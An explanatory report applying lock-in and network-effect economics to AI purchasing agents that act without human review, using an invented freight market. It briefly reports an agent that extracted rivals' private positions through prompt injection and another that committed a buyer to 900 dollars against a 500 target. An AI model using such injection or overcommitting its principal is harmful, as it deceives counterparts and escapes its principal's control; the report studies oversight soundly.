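# Increasing returns and lock-in of AI agent designs that leave out human review

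## What lock-in means and which AI agent designs leave out human review

In economics, lock-in is a state in which users of a technology, each choosing separately, stay with it even when they would prefer to share a different one. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in machines and standards such as railway track and typewriter keyboards. It might also occur with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. Some firms already let agents act without anyone checking their actions before they take effect. If those firms later want a person to check, the way agents have spread may make this hard to arrange. Nobody has yet observed this kind of lock-in, so the evidence for and against it is indirect.

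Suppose that several dozen freight companies buy transport from one another. A company moving a container from Rotterdam to a customer in Lyon, for example, needs a barge from one firm and a truck from another. Each company has an AI agent do its buying. The agents negotiate price and dates and close deals within a minute or two, and no employee reviews a deal before it binds the company. This suits everybody until bad deals come to light, such as chilled food booked onto an ordinary truck, and the companies want people to review the larger contracts again. By then, offers expire after ninety seconds, the agents exchange messages that only programs can read, and the clerks who knew the rates have left. If only one company brings back human review, it loses loads to the others.

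The story is invented, but most of its parts exist. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, counted purchasing events on the platform of Keelvar, the software company Holland founded and runs. Events in which a supplier's agent bid to a buyer's agent rose from 74 in December 2025 to 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of that month's total, and freight was among the fastest-growing categories. These are one vendor's figures about its own customers, and they fluctuate from month to month. Firms differ in how much they let AI systems decide. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart's system settles restocking terms for some cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

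### The economic terms

A technology has increasing returns to adoption when adopting it becomes more worthwhile as the number of adopters grows. Production experience alone can cause this. A carmaker that has built a million cars of one model builds the next one more cheaply, and the buyer gains even if other people's choice of car doesn't matter to them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that when rival technologies improve with adoption, chance events can determine which one wins, and the winner may be the less efficient one.

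A network effect is the form of increasing returns in which users gain from being compatible with other users. The telephone is the usual example, since each new subscriber is one more person to call. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates this direct effect from an indirect one that works through complements, the things that make a technology more useful. Software is a complement of a computer, and the more people own one type of computer, the more programs other companies write for it. Freight agents could have both effects. Roy and Das (2026), IBM consultants with such systems to sell, argue in *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* that a freight marketplace for agents cannot work until buyers and carriers both have agents worth connecting. Complements such as training courses and skilled staff would then gather around whichever design had become common.

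Path dependence means an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates it with the width of railway track. George Stephenson, who built early British railways, kept the 4 feet 8½ inch width he knew from coal carts near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader track, yet more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width.

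A switching cost is what an adopter pays or loses by changing from one technology to another. Lock-in can also depend on other people's choices. A railway that widened its track alone could no longer run its trains over its neighbours' lines, so it keeps the old width unless they change too. The users and equipment already committed to a technology are its installed base, which for railways includes the track and rolling stock in use. An adapter, such as a travel plug, lets people use incompatible technologies together, which makes the installed base less of an obstacle to switching.

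Klemperer adds that when people adopt one after another, the preferences of early adopters count for more than those of later ones. Holland reports that bidding by suppliers' agents is concentrated in frequent, urgent purchases that a formula can price. A human check is worth least for these purchases. If they determine which design becomes standard, companies that ship costlier and more unusual freight may inherit a design suited to other companies' needs.

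### The parts of an agent

Whether a person reviews an agent's work depends largely on what its builders put around the AI model. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government body, lists the usual parts, which the freight case illustrates. An order comes in for forty pallets to Lyon. The model, usually a large language model, reads the order, its standing instructions and its stored memory of earlier trips, then makes a plan. It calls a tool, here a program that looks up freight rates, and contacts the carriers' agents through a protocol, a published set of rules by which programs exchange messages. (The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another.) The model picks one of the carriers' offers and calls a second tool to book it. The booking goes through only if the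 agent's permissions allow it. The company may let the agent read rates but not sign contracts, or sign only those below 5,000 euros. A log records the steps.

A request for human approval can come at any point in this sequence, and IMDA describes four arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and in the third, only at critical steps, such as a payment above a fixed sum. In the loosest, it needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA does not recommend the strictest arrangement everywhere, because continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scale based on who controls the program. With a multi-step agent, people decide which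 functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how.

The same model and tools can often run with different amounts of human review. The logistics software company project44 (2026) sells a freight-buying agent that negotiates renewals alone, within limits the customer sets. For new carriers and spot loads (one-off shipments at the going price), the agent only makes recommendations for staff to review. Customers can start with recommendations for everything and give the agent more authority as they come to trust it.

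### Three ways review can be missing

In this report, human review means that a person examines an agent's action, or the record of it, and has the power and knowledge to stop or change the action. If an agent books a truck, an audit the next morning counts as human review if the company can still cancel the booking, but not if the truck has already left under a binding contract. A review-ready design has working pause points, records that people can read, and people able to judge them. A no-review design lacks at least one of these, so work proceeds without a point at which a person can usefully review it.

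The most obvious gap is the lack of a pause point. The freight agent finds an offer and accepts it without waiting for a person to review it. The company can add a pause to its own software fairly cheaply, but carriers have to wait as well. If their offers lapse after ninety seconds, pausing for an hour has the same effect as refusing, so the company also has to agree with its trading partners on how long offers stay open.

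An agent may also pause but give the reviewer nothing usable to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what an overseer would have to follow, including the model's written reasoning, its choice of tools, its plans and its exchanges with other components. All of this is long, dense and produced quickly. In practice, the reviewer can be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. The freight clerk would see a button marked "approve" beside four hundred lines of machine messages. The company could fix this with a different kind of record, perhaps one page showing the rejected offers, the price against last month's average and the reason for the choice. The new record would help only from the day the company installs it, since nobody can recover reasons that the system never stored.

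The last gap is in the staff's ability to review. A pause and a clear summary are of little use if nobody in the office knows what a barge to Lyon should cost in March. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight needs, and that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Studies of reviewers themselves would have to establish how strong these effects are. Closing this gap means hiring people, training them and keeping them in practice, which is probably slower than any change to software.

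Because the repairs differ, a company can make one and still have no review. A rule that every contract needs a human signature makes the agent pause, but the signature changes very little if the record is unreadable or the signer knows nothing about freight.

### Leaving a supplier and leaving a design

People who complain about software lock-in usually mean lock-in to a supplier, where a company's data and habits fit one vendor's product and moving would be expensive. Lock-in to a design is different, and Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain the economics behind this distinction in *Coordination and Lock-In*. Switching costs lock in buyers individually, because each wants its later purchases to fit its earlier ones, whereas network effects lock in a whole group, because each member wants to fit with the others. Early choices in the group then create what they call "collective switching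 costs" for everyone who comes later.

A freight company can avoid lock-in to one AI supplier and still be locked into a design that leaves out human review. *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Flexport opened its booking system through MCP to several rival AI products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. An agent can book at a negotiated rate without anyone opening Flexport's platform, and it returns a booking number and a transit time. A client unhappy with one AI supplier can connect another, but switching doesn't add or remove a step where a person approves the booking.

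Conversely, a project44 customer that goes back to receiving only recommendations changes its design but keeps its supplier. So the usual remedies for supplier lock-in, such as open protocols and portable data, do not by themselves restore human review. They might make review harder if easier connections draw more companies into a market that runs too fast for people, or they might equally help by letting a company add a review tool from a different vendor.

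### What must hold for the worry to be right

Lock-in requires that adoption raise the value of no-review designs in particular, that companies later want human review, and that their separate choices fail to bring it back.

The first of these requires a reason why growth would favour agents that never stop for human approval. Agents plausibly become more useful as others adopt them, but an agent that stops for approval on large contracts also gains from a bigger market. The most likely reason is speed. Holland points out that a supplier's agent that prices a load at two in the morning on a public holiday wins business that a human bidder never sees, and pausing becomes a greater disadvantage as more counterparts trade at that pace. Yet Holland also advises companies to require human approval for awards above a spending threshold and to keep a complete audit trail. If a market of fast agents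 can accommodate these checks, growth may favour agents in general without favouring those that leave out review.

There are several reasons to restore human review. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend 500 dollars on a phone but whose agent committed to 900. In the same research, sellers with weaker agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. Tricks that would not work on a person can also work on agents. In *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), the trade outlet PYMNTS covers an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One successful entrant extracted its opponents' private negotiating positions through prompt injection, which is text that the other agent treats as an instruction. Companies may still prefer a better agent, or a second program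 that checks the first, to human review.

The last condition is that a company is locked in only if other companies' choices keep it from adding human review. Each company would accept slower trading if the rest did too, but none will go first. A company that can switch on an approval step in the settings and lose little business is not locked in, however many of its competitors leave the step off. Even companies that meet the condition may have a way out, since Farrell and Klemperer note that lock-in is seldom absolute, and trade associations, unions and legislatures can do things that one freight company cannot. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accepts that early design choices will shape the later course of AI, but argues that forecasters underrate how far organised resistance can change a technology's course.

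### When review is not worth its cost

A no-review design may also last because it is the better choice, which economists would call efficient persistence. Suppose a company books pallet shipments at 300 euros each, one booking in 200 goes wrong, and the average loss is 200 euros. Errors then cost one euro per booking. If the clerk's time for each check costs four euros, checking loses money even if the clerk catches every error. On a yearly contract where the average loss is 20,000 euros, the same error rate costs 100 euros per contract, and a 50-euro check pays for itself if the clerk catches more than half of the errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that oversight can be expensive and can undercut an agent's main attraction, which is that it works by itself.

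An industry that skips the check on pallets is therefore not locked in, even if every company in it does the same for thirty years. FindLaw, a legal reference site, hosts a critical account of path dependence that also uses the word only for cases where people are held to something inferior while something better exists. The practical test is whether the companies would still leave review out if they could all move at once. If they would, they have what they want and are not locked in. Their customers or the public may want something different, and that conflict of interests can be a good reason for a law.

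The cost of getting all the companies to move complicates the test. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose argument Puffert summarises, include it with the other costs, so if bringing the companies together costs more than review would gain them, staying put is the efficient outcome. Their argument is part of a longer dispute, in which they sort path dependence into three degrees. For freight, it is clearer to separate the cost of reviewers' time from the cost of reaching an agreement among several dozen competitors. A company put off by the cost of reviewers' time has decided against review. The worry about lock-in concerns a company that wants review but cannot get it alone, because only the cost of reaching an agreement stands in the way.

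## Arthur's model of competing technologies, applied to review

A market can settle on one technology even though nobody chose it for the whole market. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) first described how this happens, using a model that needs little more than school algebra. The 1989 article on lock-in is the published version of that paper.

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Firms arrive one at a time, and each adopts and keeps whichever technology offers it the higher return when it arrives. Half of the firms (R-types) initially prefer A, and the other half (S-types) prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, mainly because experience with using them leads to better versions. Arthur mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once real designs had spent time in the air. The order in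 which firms arrive is random, at least to an observer who knows everything else about the market.

In the freight market, A is the no-review design and B is the review-ready design. R stands for routine shippers, which move cheap pallets and gain little from checking each booking, and S for specialist shippers, whose loads are expensive and unusual. The figures are invented and are in thousands of euros over the life of a system. nA and nB are the numbers of firms that have already adopted A and B.

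| | No-review design (A) | Review-ready design (B) |
|---|---|---|
| R-type, general form | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type, general form | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |
| Routine shipper (R) | 10 + 0.1·nA | 6 + 0.1·nB |
| Specialist shipper (S) | 4 + 0.1·nA | 6 + 0.1·nB |

The no-review design is worth 10 to the first routine shipper and 11 to one that arrives after ten other firms have adopted it.

### How a random lead becomes permanent

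The firms' choices depend on A's lead, which is nA minus nB. At first, every routine shipper takes A and raises the lead by one, and every specialist takes B and lowers it by one. Since either kind of firm is equally likely to come next, the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses.

If adoption added nothing to the payoffs (constant returns), the walk would go on forever. After 10,000 adoptions the lead would typically be around 100 either way, so A's market share would be only half a percentage point from 50%. With diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. If each adopter reduced a technology's payoff by 0.1, routine shippers would switch to B once A was 40 ahead, and specialists would switch to A once B was 20 ahead. The lead would turn back at these two limits,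 called reflecting barriers, and the market would again split about equally.

Increasing returns reverse this. A specialist finds the two designs equally good when A leads by 20, since 4 + 2 = 6. A routine shipper finds them equally good when B leads by 40. If a firm that finds them equally good joins the leader, then once A is 20 ahead, specialists adopt it along with everyone else, and its lead can only grow. The same happens to B once it is 40 ahead. These limits are absorbing barriers, because the walk never comes back from them.

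A's chance of winning follows from an old problem called the gambler's ruin, which asks whether a gambler will reach a target before going broke. Write p(d) for the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next firm raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability, so

p(d) = ½·p(d + 1) + ½·p(d − 1).

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, which means that p rises in equal steps. It is 0 at a lead of −40, where B has won, and 1 at a lead of 20. The distance between the barriers is 60 steps, and the starting point lies 40 steps above the lower one, so A wins with probability 40/60, or 2/3. In general terms, its chance is

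s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)],

which here is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2).

Arthur derives four properties of markets with increasing returns, one of which is possible inefficiency. Suppose that all firms are routine shippers and that B improves by 0.2 per adopter while A still improves by 0.1. The first firm takes A, which is worth 10 to it, over B, which is worth 6. The next takes A for 10.1. Each firm sensibly picks the option worth more to it at the time, so nobody ever tries B, although beyond forty adoptions B would have been worth more. Markets with increasing returns are also inflexible, because after lock-in a small tax or subsidy changes nobody's choice. They are unpredictable too, since an observer who knows every payoff can give the odds but cannot name the winner.

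The fourth property is dependence on small events, such as the order in which firms arrive. If twenty routine shippers arrive first and forty specialists follow, all sixty firms adopt the no-review design. If the specialists arrive first, all sixty adopt the review-ready design.

Chance has this much influence only when the two kinds of firm arrive in nearly equal numbers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement of the 1989 version, gives the formula for unequal numbers. If 55 of every 100 arrivals are routine shippers, A wins more than 99.9% of the time, and if 45 are, it wins less than 2% of the time. If the firms making the frequent, easily priced purchases that Holland described are even a modest majority of adopters, chance matters little and the no-review design almost always wins.

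The size of the market matters too, since Arthur assumes an unlimited supply of firms. With these payoffs, lock-in takes 800 adoptions on average (20 times 40). Among sixty firms arriving in random order, the no-review design would get 20 ahead only about once in a hundred cases. But if each adoption added 1 to the payoff instead of 0.1, the barriers would be 2 and 4, and lock-in would take eight adoptions on average. For a few dozen freight companies, the chance of lock-in therefore depends heavily on how much one firm's adoption is worth to the next firm.

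### When firms want review later

Arthur writes that the most common real case fits none of these versions exactly. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, but by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. Arthur suggests treating such cases as a run of R-types followed only by S-types. In the freight market, twenty routine shippers at the start would be enough to commit every later specialist to the same choice.

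The worry is that leaving out human review may suit the early years and become a problem only later. So the argument for lock-in doesn't require the early choice to have been a mistake or an accident.

Suppose that 1,000 firms have adopted the no-review design and 100 the review-ready one. Lock-in came when the no-review design led by 120 to 100, and the next 880 firms all adopted it. It is now worth 104 to the next specialist and 110 to the next routine shipper, while the review-ready design is worth 16 to either. Specialists preferred the review-ready design by 2 at the start, but it must now gain 88 in value before a specialist will choose it and 94 before a routine shipper will.

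Suppose a series of bad deals raises the value of review by 10 for every firm. If all 1,100 firms used the review-ready design, it would be worth 126 to each of them. If they all used the no-review design, it would be worth 120 to routine shippers and 114 to specialists. Ignoring the cost of moving, every firm would therefore prefer a market with review. But the next firm to arrive would get only 26 from the review-ready design, compared with 104 or 110 from the no-review design, so it chooses no review. The same is true for any rise in the value of review between 4 and 88. Within that range, the market is locked in as this report defines the term. Arthur's model does not address why firms in this position may not coordinate a move to review.

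The same figures determine the effect of a subsidy for review-ready systems. A subsidy below 88 has no effect on new adopters, and one above 94 leads every new adopter to take the review-ready design. Between 88 and 94, specialists choose review and routine shippers don't, and a new random walk begins. Arthur calls this a razor-edge because small subsidies fail to bring an excluded technology back, while large ones drive the dominant technology out.

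Early support is far cheaper. A subsidy of 1 from the first adoption onwards would move both barriers to 30 and cut the no-review design's chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2. A subsidy of 2 would cut it to 1/3, and with any subsidy over 4 the review-ready design would take the whole market from the start. Arthur therefore advises governments with a clear preference to tilt the process at the outset, but warns that a technology's eventual value may be hard to judge. This is a serious problem for review, because the bad deals that would justify a subsidy may come to light only after the period when a subsidy is cheap.

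In the model, lock-in also survives large changes in the payoffs. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations in which the winner usually stayed in place even when the strength of the network effects changed by orders of magnitude. In the freight example, this depends on the size of the lead. If the benefit per adopter fell to a tenth, specialists would still prefer the no-review design, with a payoff of 14 against 7. If it fell to a hundredth, they would return to the review-ready design, with a payoff of 6.1 against 5. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that escape normally takes a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions. Their equations show that such a force can upset a settled market, but not how strong a law about human review would have to be.

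### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

In the freight example, each adopter of the no-review design improves only that design. That assumption is doubtful for AI agents, since the same model and tools can often run with or without approval steps. Arthur notes that switching barriers also appear when the returns to one technology depend on adoption of the other, but their size changes a great deal. If nine tenths of each adopter's contribution benefited both designs, then with the same 1,000 and 100 adopters, the review-ready design would need to gain only 7 to attract the next specialist and 13 to attract the next routine shipper. If the whole contribution benefited both, adoption would give neither design an advantage. Lock-in therefore depends on the gains that help only agents working without review, such as faster deals through message formats that people cannot read.

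The model also assumes that payoffs rise without limit, an assumption Arthur drops in the 1983 paper. If the gains from experience level off, the market gradually comes to resemble one with constant returns, and "both technologies can, in this case, share the market." Suppose that each design stops improving after its hundredth adopter. With 1,000 firms using the no-review design and 100 using the review-ready one, the next specialist values the first at 14 and the second at 16, and so chooses review. If the value of review rose by a little over 4, routine shippers would choose it too. If each design instead kept improving until it had 500 adopters, specialists would still be 38 better off without review. Levelling off therefore helps the review-ready design most when it comes early. Usage data would be needed to tell whether agents' returns are levelling off.

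Markets can also stay divided because firms differ. Arthur cites two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, which shared the market into the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but required cotton from a narrow range of grades, so manufacturers with access to different raw cotton kept different machines. Specialist shippers might likewise keep human review if their loads differ enough from everyone else's.

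Firms in Arthur's model choose only once, but a freight company can replace its software every few years or change a setting tomorrow. Repeated choice doesn't by itself undo lock-in. If the 1,000 firms without review reconsidered one at a time, each would face roughly the same gap of 88 or 94 and keep its current design. The 100 firms with review might even drop it once they could buy the improved version of the design without review.

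The firms in the model also do not look ahead. In the 1989 article, Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. A specialist who expects the no-review design to become standard may adopt it before it has a lead of 20, and if enough firms do so, the expectation comes true. Foresight about a firm's own needs has the opposite effect. If routine shippers expected from the beginning that review would be worth 5 more to them within the life of the system, they would value the review-ready design at 11 and choose it over the no-review design, which they value at 10.

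Arthur's model also leaves out prices, because it assumes that the technologies are open to everyone and nobody can influence how they compete. Liebowitz and Margolis make this a central objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, arguing that the theoretical case for avoidable, inefficient lock-in needs restrictions on prices, institutions or foresight that real markets are likely to overcome. A vendor selling only review-ready agents could cut its price by 5 for the first hundred customers. After those sales, the design would be worth 16 to a routine shipper, against 10 for its unused rival, so the vendor could raise the price and earn the money back. This works only if the vendor can finance the early losses and competitors cannot copy the design once it is popular. A company like project44, which offers both ways of working in one product, has less reason to subsidize either.

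### Increasing returns without path dependence, and the reverse

Economists often illustrate path dependence with another simple model, the Polya urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles at a different level in each run, perhaps 80% in one and 63% in another. A freight market would work like this if every new firm copied the design of one earlier adopter chosen at random. Both designs would survive, in proportions set largely by the first few choices.

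Arthur considered the urn before settling on the random walk. The *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (Arthur, 1994) describes the urn as "a very special case", because the chance of adding a colour always equals that colour's current share. Arthur and two Soviet mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, worked out what happens when the chance can depend on the share in any way. For example, if each new freight firm phoned three earlier adopters and followed the majority, one design would eventually take almost the whole market.

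These generalised urns can also combine forces that favour the leader with forces that hold it back, as Dosi and Kaniovski (1994) explain in *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics*. The review-ready design could well face both. As more firms adopt it, training courses for reviewers become cheaper, but experienced freight clerks become more expensive to hire. The design might grow easily to a certain share of the market and then stop.

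Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, uses urns to prove that increasing returns and path dependence don't imply each other, though people often treat them as nearly the same thing. In one urn, drawing a brown ball adds a large and growing number of brown balls, while drawing a maroon ball adds one of each colour. Drawing either colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, so both have increasing returns. Yet brown eventually fills nearly the whole urn in every run.

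Page thinks petrol cars won in this way and would have beaten steam and electric cars however often history was repeated. Arthur thought steam might have done better with equal development. If adoption helps no-review agents much more than it helps review-ready ones, their success would resemble that of Page's brown balls. Small events would not explain the outcome, though firms could still find review hard to restore when their needs changed.

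For the reverse case, Page pairs the colours. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and vice versa, and green and brown balls form a second pair. Drawing a colour makes it less likely to be drawn next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But each pair grows like a single colour in the Polya urn, and the final shares of the two pairs depend on the early draws. Agents without approval steps and markets with very short-lived offers could support each other in the same way. A researcher who looked only at whether agents become more useful with adoption would miss this mutual support.

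Page also argues that path dependence in markets comes from the negative effects of one choice on another. For example, typewriters might come in two keyboard layouts, where each sale makes that layout more valuable and doesn't affect the other. If people can buy both, they all end up owning both, whatever the order of sales. The order starts to matter when buying one layout makes the other less valuable, or when each person can buy only one. Page counts both as negative effects. Arthur's model includes the one-purchase limit, because each firm adopts a single design.

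Freight companies don't always face such a limit. A company that lets agents renew routine contracts alone and has staff approve everything else is using both designs. The spread of unreviewed bookings would then threaten review of the larger contracts only if the two designs compete for something scarce, such as the budget for reviewers, the practice clerks need to keep up with rates, or the time carriers hold an offer open.

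## Why firms that all want review back may still not move

In the example of 1,100 firms, every firm would have gained from a market with review, yet the next firm to choose would still have chosen no review. The firms could in theory meet, agree that they want review, and all switch on the same day. In the mid-1980s, several economists worked out when such a joint move happens without outside help.

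### Three conditions behind the typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributed the survival of the standard keyboard to technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and investments that were hard to reverse. Historians dispute whether the keyboard is inferior, but these three conditions can exist in a market either way.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system are useful only if they fit together. An office needed typists who knew the keyboard layout of its typewriters, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices used. In the freight market, a company's agent has to fit the carriers' agents, the time limits on offers, and the clerks who are supposed to judge its deals. Nobody planned the whole arrangement in either case.

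QWERTY had economies of scale because each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn the layout, which made the system cheaper for the next office. Offers that expire very quickly could work the same way in the freight market, because each carrier that adopts them gives shippers another reason to do without human review.

Typists could not reverse their investment in training. For freight companies, the nearest equivalent is the loss of staff, since a company that has let its rate clerks go cannot recover their knowledge by reinstalling the old software. Puffert explains that such investments create switching costs, while interrelatedness and economies of scale make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive because so many people have to act together.

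David also noticed that by the 1890s, new mechanisms let manufacturers build other layouts cheaply, but trained typists could not cheaply learn a new one. The main makers of rival machines therefore adapted their machines to the typists, and began offering QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

Agent software is also cheaper to change than people's skills. While a company still employs people who know freight rates, it can fit the agent to them, for example by having it hold large bookings until nine in the morning and write a one-page summary of each, which favours review. After those people have left, it is cheaper to manage without them than to train replacements, perhaps by having a second program check the first. Replacements the company trains may also leave for a competitor. David gives the same reason why few offices paid to teach typing, and notes that the wartime US Navy, rather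 than an ordinary employer, tried retraining typists on a different keyboard.

Time limits on offers have no counterpart in the typewriter story. They cost almost nothing to change, but the carriers have to agree to the change, and each carrier's decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

### A market of ten firms

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who must choose a product before they know how many others will choose it. A buyer who would pay r for the product by itself will pay r + v(y) if they expect y people to be on the same network, where v(y) grows with y. If rival products are incompatible, the same costs and tastes can lead to several outcomes. When buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so that seller does dominate.

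Suppose ten freight firms all trade with one another. Each gains 1 for every partner that uses the same design, and review is worth 5 to each firm after it has paid its reviewers. All ten now work without review and get 9 each. If all of them added review, each would get 9 + 5 = 14. A firm that adds review alone gets only 5, because it no longer matches any of its partners.

| Other firms that already have review | Payoff without review | Payoff with review |
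|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 14 |

A firm therefore gains by adding review only after at least three others have done so. The market is stable when no firm uses review and when all of them do, because no firm would do better in either case by changing on its own.

If all ten firms choose at the same time, a firm doesn't have to be very optimistic about the others to choose review. If it thinks each of them will choose review with probability q, it expects 5 + 9q with review and 9 − 9q without, so review is better once q is above 2/9, or about 22%. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that people who find it hard to coordinate often fall back on tradition. If every firm assumes the others will carry on as before, q is close to zero and no firm switches.

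### When firms know what the others want

In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner proved that identical firms with full information do switch if they decide one after another. The argument, which Farrell and Klemperer summarise, starts from the last firm. If nine firms have added review, the tenth gets 14 by following them and nothing by refusing, so it follows. The ninth can work this out, so it can also count on 14 if it follows the first eight. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which can add review knowing that the rest will follow. Since no outcome gives any firm more than 14, none has a reason to hold out.

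So firms like these will not stay locked in if they all want review and all know it. But Farrell and Klemperer consider this result too strong for a market with many firms. Each firm has to see all the earlier choices and trust the reasoning of every firm still to choose, and the result fails if firms don't rely on it. The ten-firm market requires less trust, because the first firm has to trust only two of the other nine. The first firm loses 4 when it moves, the second loses 2, and the third breaks even. Each later firm gains immediately, so it needs no foresight.

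Farrell and Saloner also found that firms may stay put when they don't know one another's preferences, even if all of them would like to switch. A freight firm may not know whether its partners are tired of bad deals or pleased with quick ones. Suppose it believes that either all nine will follow it or none will. Its payoff is 9 now and would be 14 if they follow or 5 if they don't, so it switches only if it thinks the chance that they will follow is above 4/9, or about 44%. If ten such firms each put the chance at 40%, none of them switches, even though every one would have followed.

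Farrell and Saloner showed that talking may not help firms coordinate when their preferences are private. A firm that hopes to win loads from slower rivals has a reason to call for review and then not add it. Competitors may also be afraid to talk at all. Farrell and Klemperer cite American radio stations, which avoided openly coordinating on an AM stereo standard because they feared antitrust law.

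A conditional contract would be more reliable than talk. Each firm could promise to add review only if at least five others sign the same promise. A firm loses nothing by signing if too few others join, and six firms that move together would each get 10 rather than 9, even if the other four never followed. A large company could start the process without a contract. If it owned three of the ten firms and added review in all of them, each of the remaining seven would gain by following. Farrell and Klemperer therefore expect fewer coordination traps in markets where at least one layer is highly concentrated. In freight, a few very large shippers or a dominant booking platform might be able to start the process.

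Firms may also agree on review but disagree about its terms. A company that ships vaccines might want offers to stay open for a day, while one that ships pallets might want fifteen minutes. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe this as a game in which every player prefers any common standard to none, but gains more from its own favourite. The larger that extra gain, the harder each side pushes. Standards committees that need near-unanimous consent can take a very long time to agree, because a member that gives way gains nothing until the others do too.

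### The cost of going first

The cases so far have involved firms that can change quickly. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered a market where many users are already committed to the old technology and the change has to be gradual. The first to adopt the new technology then bear more than their share of the temporary cost of incompatibility, which can produce "excess inertia". They compared such firms to penguins that want to dive for fish but worry that the first one in is the most likely to meet a predator.

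Suppose that payoffs in the freight market are monthly and that each firm can change its design only when its software contract expires, with one contract expiring each month. If all the others follow on time, the first firm to add review gets 5 in the first month, then 6, 7 and 8, and is back to 9 in the fifth. It recovers its losses by the end of the ninth month, and over a two-year contract it gains 75 compared with a market in which nobody moves. If nobody follows, it loses 96. To break even on average, it must therefore be 56% sure that the others will follow, compared with 44% when they could follow at once. With a one-year contract, it would gain 15 or lose 48, so it would have to be 76% sure.

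Firms that move late can also lose. Once nine firms have review, the last has no compatible partner left and gets nothing. Farrell and Saloner describe users left on the old technology as stranded. A small carrier that cannot afford reviewers might be one of them. If firms that switch ignore the harm to those left behind, the market may switch too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. The theory therefore allows for a market that restores review too fast as well as one that never restores it.

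Sellers can influence whether firms move. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep a new technology out permanently, and that announcing a product before it is ready can be critical to whether it succeeds. A vendor of no-review agents would need to cut its price only while the first few contracts came up for renewal. A vendor of review-ready agents could announce its product early, so that firms signed shorter contracts while they waited.

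### Adapters

A firm can build an adapter without waiting for the others, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro contrast this with a common standard, which firms have to adopt jointly and which any one of them can block if the others can't pay it to agree. Sellers with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit the market as a whole, because they would lose customers to smaller rivals. A platform with most of the spot loads, for example, has little to gain from holding its offers open for other companies' reviewers.

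For freight, the adapter might be a broker that accepts a carrier's offer within ninety seconds, carries the risk for an hour while the shipper's clerk reviews it, and passes on the booking if the clerk approves. Some carriers will refuse to deal with the broker, and its fee takes part of the gain, so only a share s of the value of compatibility remains. A firm that is the only one to add review then gets 5 + 9s, which is more than 9 if s is greater than 4/9. If s is 1/2, the firm gets 9.5 and can move without the others.

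A weaker adapter still helps, as long as the partners keep the same share of their trade with the firm. A firm gains by moving after one other firm has moved if the adapter preserves a third of compatibility, after two if it preserves a quarter, and after three if there is no adapter.

Someone has to pay for the broker, however. In *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993), a converter bought by the users of one technology also benefits the users of the other, so each group would like the other to buy it. When the users of the old technology buy it, they wait twice as long as would be best for everybody. Carriers would also benefit from the broker, because it keeps cautious shippers as their customers, so carriers and shippers might each leave the cost to the other.

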